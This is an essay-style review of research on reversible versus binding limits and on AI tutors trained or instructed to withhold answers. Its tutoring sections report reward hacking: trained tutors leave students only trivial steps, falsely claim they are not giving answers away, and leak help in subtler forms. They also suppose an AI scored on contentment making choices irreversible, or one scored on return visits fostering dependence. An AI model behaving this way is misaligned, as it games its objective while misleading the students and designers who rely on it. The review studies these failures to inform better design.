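Volunteers who sorted records at such a clinic could go home whenever they got bored. People can leave most limits they choose in a similar way, and psychologists and economists have tested two claims about this. One is that the option to leave lowers the value of what people stay with, even if they never use it. The other is that limits people set for themselves work less well than limits someone else sets. If both were true, a system could best protect difficulty by choosing people's limits for them and preventing them from leaving, but people also have the most reason to fear that arrangement.

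### The print that could still go back

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, ran a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student took twelve pictures that meant something to them and learned to print two of them in a darkroom. The experimenter then asked them to give up one of the two prints, supposedly as a sample for the project's headquarters in England. She told some students that she would send the print at once, and others that she would keep it for a few days and phone them before sending it, in case they wanted to swap.

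Twenty-five of the students included in the results then lived with their choice. They rated how strongly they preferred one print to the other before choosing and again about three days later. Preference for the kept print rose more among students whose choice was final than among those who could still swap. The difference was much the same about eleven days after the darkroom session, when nobody could swap any longer. Gilbert and Ebert excluded the only student who had asked for the other print.

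Another thirty students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt a few days later. The students who lived with their choice didn't notice the effect either. Those who could swap were about as content with their arrangement as those who couldn't.

The students knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those facing a final choice may have chosen more carefully, which would explain these results more simply. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth before learning whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Among those who ranked the posters again fifteen minutes later, the chosen poster had risen by about 0.7 of a place on average if the choice was final, but had hardly moved if it could be exchanged.

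When 89 other students read a description of the poster experiment, 66 percent said they would rather be in the version that allowed an exchange. People in that version ended up liking their poster less.

Gilbert and Ebert explain this with what they call the psychological immune system, the ways people come to see their own situation in a better light. People first try to change what they don't like, and find merits in it only when they can't. The owner of a tiny sports car may enjoy feeling like an astronaut in a capsule, while someone who can still return the car keeps noticing how cramped it is.

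This harm differs from the one Yudkowsky described, in which a corridor is always in view. His player has to keep resisting the corridor, but the photography students were hardly tempted. Those who could swap rated their chance of wanting to at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula lowers a menu's value only for temptation, so it would count almost no loss here. Designers who wanted an objective to include this effect would need a separate term for it.

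### What an open choice does to attention

Lottie Bullens and colleagues looked for the mechanism in three studies, reported in *Reversible decisions* (2013). They found that after a final choice, people more easily recalled the merits of what they had chosen and the flaws of what they had rejected. After a reversible choice, people tended to recall more easily the flaws of the chosen option and the merits of the rejected one.

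Being able to reverse a choice also seems to take up attention. *Keeping one's options open* (2011), by the same group, reports that ideas connected with a decision stay more active while people can still change it, and that people with a reversible choice have less working memory to spare and feel more regret. If this also happens while climbing, a climber who could call for a lift at any moment would have a little less attention for the next hold. A later paper, *How decision reversibility affects motivation*, reports that reversible decisions make people concentrate more on avoiding mistakes than on gaining something.

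The photography students who could swap their prints reported thinking about them roughly as much as the other students did. They may not have noticed what was occupying their thoughts, or the effect may be too small to matter outside a laboratory.

Bullens and colleagues reviewed this research in *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) and concluded that it "unequivocally" shows lower satisfaction after reversible decisions. That is a strong word given how little research there is. Bullens noted in a dissertation, *Having second thoughts*, that very few studies had compared the two kinds of decision. Gilbert and Ebert's two experiments measured the satisfaction of only 54 people in total, and both results were barely statistically significant. Nobody seems to have published a close replication of either one. The effect may well be real, but its size is too uncertain for designers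 to rely on.

### From a print to a way of life

A student who keeps one of two prints owns an object and can compare it with the other print. A climber who has told the system not to lift her is in the middle of an activity, and changing her mind would end the climb. She may spend little time comparing continuing with stopping. She also lives with her rule for much longer than fifteen minutes or eleven days.

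Gilbert and Ebert come closest to discussing a limit that people live under in a footnote on marriage. They cite the psychologist David Myers, who pointed out that easier divorce should have raised the average satisfaction of couples who stayed married, since the unhappiest would have left. Instead, satisfaction with marriage in the United States had fallen every year for 25 years. Myers suggested that the possibility of leaving might be the reason. Many other things changed in those years, including what people expected of a marriage, so this is little more than a suggestion.

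Marriage also shows the danger of making choices irreversible. If people come to like what they can't change, they may do so whether or not it is good for them. An AI scored on people's contentment could then raise its score by making every choice final, including the choice of a cruel husband. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to reverse a choice can be worth the drawbacks when people know little about an option beforehand, as with a home, a job or a spouse. Living under a limit for years is more like these than like owning a poster.

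People who don't use an option to leave a limit aren't necessarily happy with it. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?* says that people rarely reverse a choice even when they aren't fully satisfied, probably because giving up something they own feels like a loss. In the post, one of the Dutch researchers describes spending a skiing holiday wondering whether a pair of exchangeable boots was too small. If nobody leaves a limit, a system could easily overestimate how satisfied people are with it.

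### Deadlines

The best-known evidence that people set their own limits badly comes from a 2002 paper on deadlines by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one study, business students could set binding deadlines for their class assignments. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports that 37 of the 51 students did so. The deadlines improved their work, but the students didn't always choose the dates that would have helped most.

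Ariely and Wertenbroch also gave people three weeks to proofread three texts. Participants earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another set its own, and a third had only the final deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that the evenly spaced deadlines produced the best work and that the self-set ones helped somewhat. This would mean that a system that can determine where a limit belongs should set it there rather than leave the decision to the person.

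But Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, did not find the same result when they repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. Deadlines made almost no difference to the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Unwillingness to set limits doesn't explain this, since around nine in ten of those who could set deadlines did so for each text. They spread the deadlines out sensibly, at about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given almost the same results. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, published the replication in August 2026.

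The two studies differ in other ways. Hyndman and Bisin had participants type corrections on a screen, and they wrote their own instructions because neither Ariely nor Wertenbroch could supply the originals. Many of their participants gave up, and even the group that handed in the most submitted only 52 percent of the texts, whereas everyone in the original study apparently finished all of them. The original figures are also puzzling, because many participants should have lost money under the stated pay rule, but Ariely recalled that the problem never came up.

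The replication had about 40 people in each group, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the original, but it could have missed a small one. It removes the main experimental reason for thinking that people set their own deadlines worse than an expert would, though it doesn't show that they set them equally well.

Firmer deadlines have done even worse. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, who offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60 percent finished when they could spread the hours as they liked, compared with about 40 percent when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. One reason may be that they had to meet every weekly target. A person with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of four targets has only a 41 percent chance of meeting them all, if the weeks are independent.

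In a 2020 experiment, Bisin and Hyndman gave people tasks that they couldn't hand in late, and people again completed less than they did without deadlines. Participants put off the work until just before each deadline and then found it harder than they had expected. People can therefore fail to meet a firm limit even when they fully intend to keep it, because it leaves no room for a bad week or a wrong estimate of the work.

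### A deposit against smoking

The proofreading deadlines put at most a few dollars at stake. Giné and colleagues tested a firmer limit on a much harder task, quitting smoking. On the Philippine island of Mindanao, a local bank offered 781 smokers a savings contract. Those who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and for six months could add money but not withdraw any. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

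Eighty-three people, or 11 percent, signed. Most smokers in the group had said they wanted to quit at some point in their lives, but only about one in eight of these signed. Even among those who wanted to quit immediately, only about one in six signed.

Of the 83, 29 passed the test at six months and 54 failed. Six months later, the bank gave a surprise test with none of their money at stake, and 21 of the 83 passed, including 7 who had lost their deposits.

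The bank chose at random who would be offered the contract, so Giné and colleagues could also compare everyone who got the offer with a control group that got only information about quitting. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent passed the surprise test, depending on how one counts people who didn't take it. The offer raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points.

This is a substantial effect for such a cheap program, but the contract alone can't account for all of it. Even the lower figure implies about 27 extra quitters among the 781, but only 21 signers passed at twelve months, and some of them would have quit without a contract. Perhaps the offer encouraged a few people to quit even though they turned it down, or perhaps chance made the estimate too high.

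The contract was also less firm than it looks, because people couldn't take back money they had paid in but didn't have to pay in more. Those who passed had an average of 1,080 pesos at stake by the end, and those who failed had 277. Halfway through, only about one in ten of those who would fail were still making a deposit in any given week. People who felt themselves slipping could keep their losses down by not adding money, so the limit was weaker for those who needed it more.

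Visits from a deposit collector seem to have mattered as well. When a collector came each week, 12 percent of smokers signed, compared with 4 percent when they had to take the money to the bank themselves. One woman who quit thought the visits had helped by reminding her. The study can't separate the effect of fearing to lose money from the effect of not wanting to smell of smoke when the collector came.

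### Choosing how hard a game is

A player who can lower a game's difficulty at any time can avoid its challenge. The closest large experiment, *Is difficulty overrated?*, used an online educational game. In a test covering 10,472 play sessions, the researchers randomly assigned a difficulty level to some players and let others choose their own. Those who could choose did so by picking their opponent's skill level, according to *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020). Moderately hard games most motivated the players who chose their difficulty, while the easiest games most motivated those who had it assigned.

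People who pick a moderately skilled opponent are probably keener or better players to begin with, and might have enjoyed playing at any level. Their enjoyment therefore doesn't show that choosing a challenge makes people enjoy it, though that may be true and would fit Gingerich's view that games are valuable partly for the freedom they give. The random half of the experiment doesn't have this problem, and its results count against assigned difficulty. A system that made this game harder because challenge is good for people would have made it less motivating.

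Some of the enjoyment credited to difficulty may come from suspense. In *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, a study of a competitive video game, Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015) found that players felt most competent when they won by a wide margin but enjoyed close games more because of the suspense. Another experiment in *Is difficulty overrated?* also found that close games were good for motivation. These findings support one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a race, that there should be a real chance of losing. Designers could keep that chance by matching players of similar skill, without making the game harder to play.

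These experiments let people choose the difficulty beforehand, which is different from having a way out in the middle of a hard level. No published experiment seems to have given half its players a button for skipping the level and then compared both halves. The comparison would have to include everyone who had the button, not only those who never pressed it, because those players would mostly be the ones who were enjoying themselves anyway. Until someone runs such a study, the evidence that an unused exit spoils a challenge consists of players' complaints about particular games and the experiments on prints and posters.

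### How firm a limit to offer

People's willingness to bind themselves varied enormously from one experiment to another.

| Offer | What the firmer option cost | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A final choice of poster, as described to students | The chance to exchange it | 34 percent |
| Deadlines for class assignments | The freedom to hand work in later | 73 percent |
| Deadlines for proofreading, in the replication | $2 for each day late | About 90 percent |
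| The smoking contract | Savings averaging about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income | 11 percent |

The groups aren't strictly comparable. The proofreaders had already signed up for the work when they were asked on screen about deadlines, while the bank's staff approached smokers in the street. Still, about nine in ten of the smokers wouldn't risk their savings to quit, so it would be surprising if many people gave up the possibility of rescue to make a climb more serious. If people chose all their own limits, there would probably be many loose limits and few firm ones. That needn't be a failure, since not many people want to climb dangerous cliffs now.

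That people underrate firm limits, as the photography students did, is a weak reason for a system to impose them. The known benefit is that people like a print or a poster slightly more, and the experiments on study hours show that imposing firm limits can also do harm. Some people, however, know that open choices bother them. *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that some of the most extreme "maximizers", people who always look for the best option, preferred final decisions as a way of coping with anxiety. A system could offer such people a firm limit and still let everyone else change their minds.

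Looser limits can work better than strict ones. *Loose knots* (2025) describes a savings program for schoolchildren in Uganda. Some children received their savings as vouchers for school expenses only, while others received cash. The cash group saved more. When the program also involved their parents, they spent more on school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests. The voucher accounts brought no such improvement. This suggests starting with the weakest limit that has a chance of working, such as a day's notice before an AI tutor's study mode switches off, and making it stricter only for people who ask.

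It is hard to find out whether people would approve of the firmness afterward. If people grow fond of what they can't change, asking them while a limit still binds them will overstate their approval. It is fairer to ask whether they would sign up again once the limit has run out. Giné and colleagues interviewed three people who had passed the six-month test, about three years after the bank first offered the contract. Two still didn't smoke, and both believed they would have quit eventually without it. The third worked in a bar, had started smoking again soon after the first year, and wasn't sure she would sign a second time. None of the three regretted the contract, but all of them had got their money back, so it would have been better to ask the 54 people who had not.

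Limits that expire make such questions possible. A climber could give up the lift for one season and decide in the autumn whether to do so again. This works for difficulty, where a bad decision wastes a summer at worst. It doesn't work for giving up rescue, because the climbers with the most reason to regret that choice would have died before the autumn. The experiments also judge deadlines and deposits by whether people get something they want anyway, such as a finished text or healthy lungs. A climber who gives up rescue wants the limit itself to be firm, and a deposit can't replace that.

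## AI systems told to leave some of the work to people

AI systems that hold back help already exist. A tutoring system that could solve a student's equation may instead ask for the student's next step, because it was instructed to leave that work to the student or rewarded in training for doing so. This is a small working example of the specification reply, and researchers can check whether the system keeps to the limit and whether students are better off. They can also experiment at little risk, because a student who gets too little help only fails a practice problem.

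### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

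During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The table gives approximate scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
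| Tutor told to withhold solutions | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores compared with a textbook. Withholding solutions therefore seems to have prevented the harm without increasing what students learned.

The two AI systems also differed in the information they were given. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the tutor's instructions contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. The plain chatbot had neither, and it was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Still, the evidence suggests that copying, rather than the chatbot's errors, harmed students' learning. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" They did worse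 on practice problems where the chatbot made more logical errors, but there was no sign that they also did worse on the matching exam problems.

Students misjudged how the AI affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. In the effort experiments, people's later ratings were a better guide to which difficulties they found meaningful than their choices were. Here, ratings would have been a poor guide, and without the exam nobody would have known that the chatbot had harmed learning.

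### What later trials found

Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

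The time limit may explain part of the difference from the Turkish results. Students with AI put the time they saved on writing into reading and searching, but students doing homework in their own rooms can stop early instead.

What students ask for also seems to matter. Judging by their ChatGPT logs, 61 percent of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9 percent had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays than the students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. Because students chose how to use AI, other differences between them could explain this.

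Two other studies are less encouraging. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in a university course on mathematical proofs, students who got earlier access to AI earned higher homework scores but showed no detectable difference on the next exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading. Once the help was removed, they gave up sooner and did worse.

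An AI tutor that leaves the student's work to the student can still replace the human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent learning gains, defined as a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An objective that keeps the work difficult for the student does nothing to keep the human tutor needed.

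### A price on giving the answer away

The Turkish tutor withheld solutions because its instructions told it to. Designers can also train a model to withhold them, which requires stating the limit as a number. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this by having a small language model tutor another language model that played the student. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had given the answer away or taught badly in some other respect. The reward was

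reward = share of attempts that were correct − λ × (1 if any judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0)

The designers choose λ, the penalty for a conversation the judges reject. Suppose the simulated student gets 7 out of 8 attempts right after hearing the answer, and 4 out of 8 after hearing only hints. If the judges reject the first conversation and accept the second, telling earns 0.875 − λ and hinting earns 0.5. Hinting therefore earns the tutor more only if λ is above 0.375.

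The researchers trained tutors with a range of penalties. The improvement column shows how much the simulated student's success rate rose after the conversation.

| Penalty λ | Improvement, in percentage points | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

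As the penalty rose, the tutor generally gave away fewer solutions and its student solved fewer problems, though the trend was uneven. A stricter version gave every rejected conversation the same negative reward, however well the student did afterward. It gave away solutions about as rarely as the tutor with the highest ordinary penalty, but its student improved by only 12.6 points. Withholding solutions also doesn't guarantee that the student learns. One version of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, gave away the solution in under 1 percent of conversations but raised the success rate by only 4.3 points.

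In the mountain example, a penalty for each catch worked only if it made a rescue score worse than a death, and hardly anyone thinks a rescue is worse. Designers of tutoring systems, however, can set a penalty that matches their own judgment, because a teacher can sensibly prefer that a student fail a practice problem rather than copy the answer.

They still have to define giving the answer away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with low penalties took shortcuts, such as doing everything except the last sum and then asking the student for 2 + 3. One of their examples of good guidance shows how hard the definition is to get right. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square root key and gets 9. The tutor has the student work out that 9² is 81, then says that the correct answer would have been 81 and that it isn't giving the answer away. When it asks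 for the answer, the student replies "81", and the tutor praises the student for figuring it out alone. The answer is also wrong, because 81 is the number the person started with, and its square is 6,561.

### Testing the student alone

A deeper fault in the 2025 reward was that the simulated student retried the same problem with the whole conversation in view, so a tutor could raise its score by supplying an answer to copy. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the simulated student instead gets a new problem of the same kind and can see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so raising the success rate from 20 to 60 percent gives a reward of 0.5. If the tutor says something false or hands over the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead.

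The new test was not enough by itself, even though the answer to one problem is no use in the next. A small version of the tutor trained without the penalties gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent with them. The simulated student improved by almost the same amount either way. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's score but didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage the behavior.

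If the simulated student learned as much when the tutor gave answers, the rule against giving them may seem unnecessary. The best reply is that a language model is a poor stand-in for a teenager, who may stop trying once an answer is available. The evidence for withholding answers comes from studies of human students, such as the Turkish trial, and the simulation can't provide that evidence. The comparison also rests on only one training run of each version.

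On the new test, the 2025 tutor gave students the solution in 83 percent of conversations, far more often than its own paper reported for any version trained with a penalty. Part of the gap may come from a stricter definition, since Macina and colleagues also count conversations where the tutor leaves the student only a trivial step. Much larger general-purpose models kept to the limit fairly well without special training. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave students the solution in 5 percent of conversations.

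Training also removed a useful teaching habit. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help and set work for students to do alone. The largest of the new tutors stopped doing this entirely, because the reward covered only one conversation about one problem, and the benefits of independent work come later. It more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, which helps within the conversation. To train a tutor that students eventually stop needing, a designer would have to score students over a term or a year. A company that scored the tutor by how often students came back would reward it for keeping them dependent.

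*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) reports that instructions alone don't reliably keep a capable model from giving answers when a frustrated student presses it. Pisan's tutor, which teaches programming, therefore puts the limit outside the language model. A conventional program sets the most help the model may give at each turn, on an eight-step scale. Another removes any solution code, and a separate language model checks risky replies. Each fix exposed a subtler way of giving too much help. Once the tutor stopped giving whole solutions, it named the exact bug, and once that stopped, it recited too many general facts. Similarly, a system forbidden to catch climbers could still help them too much by strengthening the handholds overnight. Pisan's tutor eventually met all four standards set for it, which is some evidence that designers can close such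 gaps one by one if they can watch for them.

### Study modes with an off switch

Commercial assistants let users decide whether the limit applies. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that leads students through a problem with questions and hints. The company's head of education told reporters that "learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, Education Week). If a student asks for the answer, the assistant replies that working it out is a better way to learn. But users can turn the mode off at any point in a conversation (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025). Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a similar learning mode. An Anthropic education specialist says that students themselves worry that shortcuts will stunt their minds (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*).

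OpenAI built study mode from written instructions, which it could revise quickly, and accepted that the assistant would sometimes behave inconsistently. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI announced a plan to train the behavior into its main models later. It has since run a randomized study with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. According to OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, the company found the early results encouraging but had not finished the analysis.

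Students can turn study mode off with one click and without penalty. How many do so probably depends on what they have to gain. At Middlebury, most students who used AI asked it to explain things, even though it would have written their essays. In Turkey, where practice scores counted toward final grades, students most often asked the plain chatbot for the answer.

The students who leave study mode may also be those who most need it. In the proof course, once students could choose for themselves, the less confident ones used AI more, and students who used the chatbot more scored lower on later exams. Struggling students might have used it more and scored lower anyway, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot held them back. But the pattern resembles that of the smokers in Mindanao who stopped adding to their deposits when they felt themselves slipping. A day's notice before study mode switches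 off might keep some of these students in it.

Outside study modes, an assistant has to judge whether someone wants to learn or just wants the work done. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. This is close to Kanygina's view that only a considered decision can release people from duties to themselves. Anthropic's standard makes the limit depend on what the person wants on reflection, which the assistant has to guess from a few lines of text.

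### The case against frictionless AI

In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) extend the argument for difficulty from classrooms to life in general. They use "friction" to mean the difficulty people meet in pursuing a goal, along with the frustration and correction that often come with it. In their example, a hiker who walks to a summit meets friction that people who take a chairlift avoid. They argue that moderate friction helps people learn, stay motivated and find meaning in what they do, while too much overwhelms them. They also fear that people who let AI do the work will lose the motivation to do it themselves and so depend on AI even more.

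They raise an obvious objection to their view, which is that washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove effort, and hardly anyone wants to give them up. They answer that AI takes over intellectual and creative work, while earlier machines took over physical or clerical work. They add that AI removes nearly all the effort, including the part that does people good, while a washing machine removes only drudgery.

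The kind of work matters more on Hurka's theory, which most clearly values planning and skill, than on Bradford's, which also counts the effort of washing clothes by hand. The other half of the answer is stronger, but it needs a way to tell useful effort from drudgery. For teaching, *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) counts effort as useful when it goes into the skill the student is trying to build. AI may take over formatting and looking things up, but it should stay out of the student's first hard attempt and the final test. A designer can use this rule to decide what AI should leave to people, and it would never lead a system to make chores harder.

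It gives less guidance about people who aren't trying to build a skill. Zohar and colleagues accept that people late in their careers can use AI to save time, because they have already learned to persevere, while younger people still need the struggle. That advice makes sense if young people will later need what they learn.

They make a similar argument about companionship. Loneliness is painful, but it pushes people to call a friend or repair a relationship, and an AI companion that soothes it may remove that push. They would not deny one to an isolated widow of 85. For a lonely teenager, they think losing the correction that real friends provide matters more. But a system that withheld comfort to get the teenager to make friends would be leaving them in pain for a benefit that might never come. A student whose tutor withholds an answer suffers much less and can usually see the reason for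 the wait.

Some people now choose the less convenient way on purpose, such as cooking a meal they could have ordered, a 2026 fashion called "friction-maxxing". They impose this rule only on themselves, and an AI system just has to respect it. The fashion is good evidence that some people want more difficulty than their devices leave them. It gives little reason to think the rules will last, because anyone tired of cooking can order dinner. It also doesn't help people who never notice that they are losing something, like the Turkish students who didn't realize they had learned less.

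### Skills that nobody will need

A tutor withholds the answer so that the student learns to solve problems without help, a skill that an exam can measure. Little of this reasoning applies in a world where nobody will ever need to solve an equation. In that world, the 17 percent loss from the plain chatbot would be like losing some skill at chess. It might still matter to a student who enjoyed mathematics, but a school would need another reason to withhold answers from a student who didn't.

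Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, looks for that other reason. Yao imagines an AI that flawlessly carries out any task people specify, but has no authority to decide what the tasks should be or who should answer for the results. Many tasks and skills would then become obsolete, as grinding grain by hand has for most people. The learning wouldn't necessarily be obsolete, because people may have acquired something else along the way. For example, a student who writes essays learns to order evidence and to recognize when a conclusion should be resisted.

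Yao calls this kind of learning "post-instrumental". The name is misleading for readers who know Bostrom's use of the word, because in Yao's world people still need what they learn. They have to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or rebuild arrangements that harm them, and take part in shared practices. If they lose these abilities, the essays and official letters may keep improving while fewer people can tell whether they are right. A benefits office could send applicants perfectly consistent decisions that nobody they can reach can explain.

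To prevent this, Yao would keep what the article calls formative friction, such as asking people to state a goal before a system optimizes for it, or to face a counterargument before they submit a claim. Yao would remove exclusionary friction, such as needless paperwork and confusing appeals. The burden should be proportionate to the stakes, and people should be able to challenge it. Designers could write much of this into an objective. They would also have an unusually good answer to the complaint that the difficulty is artificial, because people who govern themselves have to understand what they are deciding.

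That answer depends on the AI having no authority over goals. If people gave it that authority too, and it governed wisely, they would no longer need political judgment to be well governed. Yao could reply that they would have given up something they had reason to keep, and Pettit would say that they were living under a master. Both replies defend people's control over their lives, but neither gives a reason to keep long division, since a citizen can challenge a housing decision without it. The article adds that some goods disappear with a process even when people can still get the result. A seminar, for example, gives students the experience of making a claim and having somebody object. This is closer to the case of the useless skill, but it is a better reason to keep seminars than to keep any particular subject hard.

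Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, starts from a related fear, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "enfeeblement". People leave so much to machines that they forget how to run their own civilization and become like passengers on a cruise ship. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people would stop caring about things. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without a guarantee, and keeping promises to others. On this view, a system that always picks the best option and drafts every message takes away the occasions for practicing them. Rousse wants designers to support people's ability to care instead of catering to their immediate wishes, for instance by helping someone think through a risky choice without making it for them.

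This reason could still apply after practical need ends, because people would still have to care about something for their lives to seem worth living. But Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, and nobody yet knows whether people who delegate their messages come to care less about their friends. They might care just as much and see their friends more often. It is also unclear from the argument which difficulties to keep. A passionate gardener practices all four skills, so a system could make mathematics effortless for her without weakening her ability to care.

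Rousse also claims that people keep forming new values through what they do together, so there is no fixed set to write down. This is harder for designers to accommodate, because an objective that protects a list of valuable difficulties can protect only those that people value when they write the list. A list written in 1700 would probably not have included climbing mountains for pleasure, so a system following it would have had no reason to leave any summit without a lift.
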